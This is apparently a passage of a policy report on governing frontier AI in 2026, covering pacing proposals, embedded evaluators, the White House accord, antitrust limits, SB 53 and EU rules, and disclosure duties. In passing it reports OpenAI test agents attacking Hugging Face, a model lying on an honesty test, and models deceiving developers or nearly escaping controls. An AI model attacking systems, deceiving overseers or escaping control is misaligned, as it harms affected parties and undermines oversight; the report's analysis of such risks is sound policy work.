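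By the end of November the companies had announced no common limit on their pace, and Amodei had turned to legislation. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait in the meantime. A few hours after he published his proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The two leading companies still have to agree on what to limit, since Amodei's proposal restricts the speed of development and the other restricts how capable the systems may become.

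### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would admit them too.

Anthropic announced its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and should never accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture may find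 the first condition hard to meet because it helps businesses deploy AI.

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has more freedom. By mid-October, six of its staff had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

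Before these terms became public, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about exposing their trade secrets. thezvi called the original commitments excellent but concluded after Amodei's second essay that the companies were not providing the full access they had promised.

METR's access is probably the most useful result of the 2026 proposals, because it gives Anthropic's rivals some reason to believe what the company tells them about its safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that discovers a broken promise can only report it.

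### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

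At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, or around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

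The accord currently sets no limit on speed, though its auditors might one day check one. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

### Talks with China

Even if American companies all agreed to slow down, they could still fear a Chinese developer. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the work had begun. He said the two governments were setting up a channel for warnings about serious incidents and expected to exchange advice on testing models before release (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). He did not mention a limit on the pace of development.

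In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that for the warning channel to work, each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the relationship might not allow much more than the September summit had achieved, because China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

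Amodei wants the United States to restrict China's supply of advanced chips while it negotiates. A critic in The New Indian Express compares this approach with a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's scenarios, the leader would pause, but the other side would use the pause to catch up. According to the critic, this scenario ends in the model when the country that is behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it loses access to chips. Exchanging evidence about incidents might therefore help an agreement more than export controls would.

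Even if chip controls don't change China's mind, they could still slow its progress, which would let the leaders go more slowly for longer before China catches up. But the controls also create distrust. Alberto reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to restrain Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. A government that believes this is less likely to accept inspectors.

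mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether a treaty is necessary at all. If Chinese developers make progress largely by copying public American models, slower American releases would slow them too. That would help to protect the lead, and it makes Musk's idea of withholding new capabilities more useful than it first appears. But it works only as far as Chinese developers really depend on copying, and they would have every reason to learn to manage without it.

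### Would competition law allow it?

Competing companies that agree to produce less usually break the law, because customers end up with fewer products and higher prices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an American court could treat an agreement to slow AI development in two ways. If the court saw it as a "naked" restriction on output, meaning its only purpose was to limit production, the agreement would be illegal in itself, and the court would be unlikely to accept safety as a defence. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

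The companies have reason to worry that a court might reject a safety argument. A society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same might look to a regulator like an invitation to collude.

The law leaves room for some cooperation. Companies could fund safety research together while each set its own timetable. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view this very differently from a joint decision to slow down. Each company can also admit evaluators on its own. For a shared limit, Amodei suggested that the government mediate or waive competition rules. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes his request as a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits. Congress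 could also create an exemption, since existing law only partly protects joint research.

Competition law is a serious obstacle to a private deal between developers, but the US government could remove that obstacle fairly easily if it wanted to. President Trump has so far shown little interest in slowing down, and he answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Could rivals check the pace?

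Amodei compares a limit on AI's self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and calls such a limit barely possible. A critic in The New Indian Express replies that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The critic prefers a comparison with the 1963 test ban, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them.

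Anthropic's own delay shows how little outsiders can see. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin in January. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches infers that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

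Evaluators inside each company could answer much of this. They would only need to tell rivals whether a large training run had started or whether staff had used a new model in forbidden research, not how the model works. An agreement could therefore start with the dates of large training runs, which someone with access to the computers can confirm, and leave out vague measures such as the rate of self-improvement. A developer might still hide work in many small experiments, and inspectors would have to be inside every important company, including those in China.

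### Are the leaders protecting their position?

Fudan University notes that Anthropic issued its June report within days of reportedly filing for a stock market listing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a coordinated slowdown would protect large companies because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. It also questions METR's independence because some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, which was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

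Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a simpler reason for doing without an agreement. He said that a company that isn't confident a product is safe shouldn't release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Nvidia sells chips to the developers, so it has a stake in whether they slow down too. His advice covers only release, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing.

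Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage invites some suspicion. His November essay did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay was reported, although index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

A leading developer can want an agreement for selfish reasons and still propose one that makes everyone safer, so the terms matter more than the motive. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. If the limit applies only above a certain level of capability, the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up, and a small newcomer faces no restriction for years. Anthropic and OpenAI could dispel much of the suspicion about their motives by asking for this second kind of limit and accepting that they might lose their lead.

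## What can law and regulators add to a company's own safeguards?

Rival developers have not yet agreed on a common limit, but a legislature could impose one on all of them. The law can also let outsiders enforce promises a company has made, although it gives very few people that power.

### Who can enforce a mission?

If the directors of an American charity neglect its purpose, the state attorney general can investigate them, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove them. Attorneys general have the most leverage when a charity needs their consent, as OpenAI did when it restructured in 2025. They obtained terms from OpenAI then, but to enforce those terms they would have to prove that the company had broken them, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

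On 22 July 2026 Bracy reported that the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had confirmed in reply to a public records request that it was investigating OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only the day before, so the investigation probably began over something else.

Charity law does not apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because no charity owns or controls them. An attorney general could sue either company for deceiving its customers, but not for failing to benefit humanity.

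Members of the public usually can't sue a charity over its mission. If everyone who might benefit could sue, charities would spend their donations fighting people who disagreed with them. The problem would be worst at OpenAI, which is meant to benefit all of humanity. But the rule leaves the public with no remedy if the attorney general is busy, cautious or satisfied with a settlement.

In an unlisted public benefit corporation (PBC) such as OpenAI, shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares to sue over the mission. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November 2026, that stake would be worth $25 billion. Most investors that large, such as Microsoft, invested to earn a return. The OpenAI Foundation is an exception, but it could replace the directors instead of suing.

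### Why Musk's lawsuit settled so little

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued as a donor. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of stealing a charity and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove both men from their posts and undo the restructuring.

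To win, Musk had to show that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a formal charitable trust and that the two men later violated it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI denied that his donations came with a commitment to remain a nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, and one said it had generated about $200 billion for the nonprofit.

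On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal commentary on the case, the verdict form required them to skip the remaining questions if they reached that conclusion, so they did not decide who was right. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, FindLaw reported. The cut-off for the trust claim was August 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he discovered the broken promise in 2022, but the jury concluded he knew enough by 2021.

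Deadlines like these work better for a theft than for gradual mission drift. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, took more money from Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may not be able to show much harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the pattern is clear. Musk made a similar point in court, saying that fearing a car theft was different from having your car stolen, according to SFist.

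Musk had founded a competing AI company, xAI, before he sued OpenAI. Deadlines for filing a lawsuit stop rivals from holding back a complaint until suing would help them. Public officials have more time, since California law gives the attorney general ten years to bring a case to enforce a charitable trust.

Musk promised to appeal. DW reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. By mid-August she had not granted his request for a separate final judgment, which would have let him appeal at once, and Mondaq found no notice of appeal. The competition claims, which she had set aside for a second phase, were continuing alongside mediation. The trial produced much evidence about how OpenAI changed, but the court did not rule on whether it had betrayed its mission.

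### How easily a company can drop a legal form

xAI itself began as a public benefit corporation, in Nevada. It had given up that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

The change attracted so little attention that *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, a Basis Point Insight article that cites a 2025 book, still described xAI as a PBC. The article calls the PBC form "ethics-washing", a way for companies to look accountable and avoid stricter oversight. Its mistake about xAI supports its argument, because a status that a company can drop without its critics noticing probably wasn't restraining it much.

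Delaware also makes it easy for a company to stop being a PBC. The company has to amend its certificate of incorporation, which since 2020 has normally required only the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares, down from two-thirds.

OpenAI and Anthropic have added restrictions on themselves beyond those of the public benefit corporation (PBC) form. OpenAI cannot change the mission in its certificate without the Foundation's written approval, and Anthropic's special shares give several groups a say in changes to its structure. These restrictions protect the mission better than the PBC form does, but a company that wanted only the PBC label could leave them out.

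### How a statute can bind every rival

An enforcer inside the company can also provoke the owner into overruling it, which a company cannot do to a regulator. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper, argues that people appointed to guard a mission can be "worse than useless". At Ben & Jerry's, for example, the directors' stand on the West Bank led the owner, Unilever, to make sales there permanent.

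A statute can also change what competitors do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a law that made both labs careful would leave each safer without either having to trust the other's promise. It would also apply to newcomers, and companies could obey it without breaking competition law.

A lab in a country without such a law could still race ahead. Europe can set conditions for anyone who sells there, but it has less control over what a foreign developer does in its own lab.

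California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents |
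| Who enforces them | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a release because a model is dangerous? | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

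The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its developer to withdraw it. This might not stop the most dangerous work, because the developer could still sell the model elsewhere or use it only inside the company. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban.

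The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. With annual revenue of $35 billion, it could face a European fine of about $1 billion.

SB 53 may also leave some of the most useful warnings unreported. A loss of control over a model is reportable only if someone dies or is injured, although a model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count in some circumstances. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so lawyers could dispute whether SB 53 required a report. Regulators need to hear about near misses because a similar incident with a more capable model might be catastrophic.

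### Who decides whether a company kept its word?

Both state laws rely on safety frameworks that the companies write, and neither requires an independent body to check compliance before a release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes collected by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to these policies.

In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

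In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy called for new safety evaluations after a material improvement in performance. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had carried out additional evaluations. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later suggested that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

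OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, also released that month, was its first model to reach the "High" level for cyber abilities. Critics argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that ability.

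The Midas Project campaigns against these companies, and each company had at least an argument in its defence. But a company can win an argument much more easily when it also decides the result. California's attorney general could now challenge a similar decision in court, though probably only after the model's release.

### Why binding promises can become weaker

SB 53 makes a company's promises more credible because the company can be fined for breaking them, but this also gives careful companies a reason to promise less. If one lab promised to test each model for six months, another promised two weeks, and both stopped after three months, only the first could be fined.

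Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines risk levels without tying them to binding safeguards. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the European code.

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's new document with its voluntary Preparedness Framework and identified four promises that the legal version leaves out or weakens:

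- OpenAI would stop further development when a model reached a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research.
- It would work with outsiders to evaluate models and test their safeguards, whereas the legal version says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
- An internal Safety Advisory Group would be responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards.
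- The rules would cover models used inside the company, whereas the legal version largely concerns models released outside it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so the narrower scope could matter a great deal. But SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and regulators could press OpenAI on whether its document explains this adequately.

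OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to put only what the law requires into a document that can lead to fines, and to keep more ambitious plans where it can revise them. But OpenAI would then face legal penalties only for breaking the weaker promises.

The stronger document, OpenAI's framework, has problems too. OpenAI had meant to add safeguards for critical-level models before any model reached that level. But it classified its Astra model as critical in cyber operations before adding them, and was still updating the framework in September.

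Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thinks SB 53 is right to leave the details to developers, because the technology changes too quickly for politicians to write good standards. Gallagher agrees about politicians but cites accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal agency oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to work out the technical tests. Common minimum standards would solve the six-month problem, because the second lab could no longer take only two weeks. They would also make audits more useful, since a company can pass an audit of its own commitments if those commitments require nothing of it.

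### What investors and employees can reveal

A stock market listing brings a company under securities law, which punishes misleading statements to investors. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) expects listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give shareholders and campaigners new ways to hold AI companies to their word.

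Disclosure looks more useful than shareholder votes, because outside shareholders cannot win a vote at Anthropic, and OpenAI's Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had delayed a model for safety reasons, they could sue, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, could take action.

A coalition of more than 50 organisations has asked the SEC to delay OpenAI's listing until the company explains what its unusual structure could cost investors. Bracy, a member, points out that OpenAI's certificate does not define the "safety and security decisions" over which the nonprofit has authority. The request is reasonable, because an investor would want to know who can halt the company's main product. But the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure for larger listings.

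*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every listed company follow the same disclosure rules for AI incidents as for cyberattacks. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report serious cyberattacks within four days of finding them material (important to investors) and describe each year how they manage the risk. The paper also proposes reversing the 2012 changes to the law that made it easier for large companies to stay private, because otherwise a developer can avoid the rules by not listing.

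Their examples of incidents that companies should report include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that affect many customers. These are mostly events that hurt the business. An incident in which a model almost escapes may harm nobody and have no effect on the share price, so a rule written for investors could fail to cover it.

Employees are more likely to know about incidents. Not For Private Gain reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while". SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another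 team who sees strange messages between agents may have to rely on more general employment law.

Even employees protected from dismissal have a financial reason to stay quiet, because a report that delays a model could lower the value of their shares. Securities law partly offsets this by offering whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for breaches of that law. A warning to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees might do more good than one to the SEC, because the committee or trustees could act before anyone had broken a law.

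### Companies can capture regulators too

Regulators need information and expertise that developers control, and politicians need support that developers can give or withhold. Resource dependence theory predicts that these needs will give developers influence over the people who are supposed to restrain them.

Industry lobbying may weaken legal safeguards, as it may have done in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law that gave companies a duty of care and required them to assess the effects of their systems. MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, says the state then removed both provisions after more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked to weaken the law. The number of lobbyists doesn't prove that they caused the change, and some of their objections may have been sound, but few groups that supported the law could afford to lobby on that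 scale.

Companies can also challenge laws in court, though they don't always succeed. In November 2026, appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's attempt to block a California law on disclosing training data (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*).

Several regulators are harder to capture than one. If California weakens its rules, New York and the European Union can keep theirs, and a company that sells in all three places has to satisfy the strictest. The White House's March 2026 proposal matters for this reason, because it asked Congress to override state AI laws and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. A single national law with demanding minimum standards could still ease the race between companies better than a mixture of state laws, but the White House proposed no such standards for frontier developers' safety frameworks.

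A regulator that companies cannot influence may still misuse its power. The Pentagon used its legal powers to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on Claude, and an official who could block any model might use that power to win a similar dispute. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the official to publish reasons for each decision and letting a court review the decision quickly. The published reasons would also make it easier to see when a regulator had become too lenient with a company.
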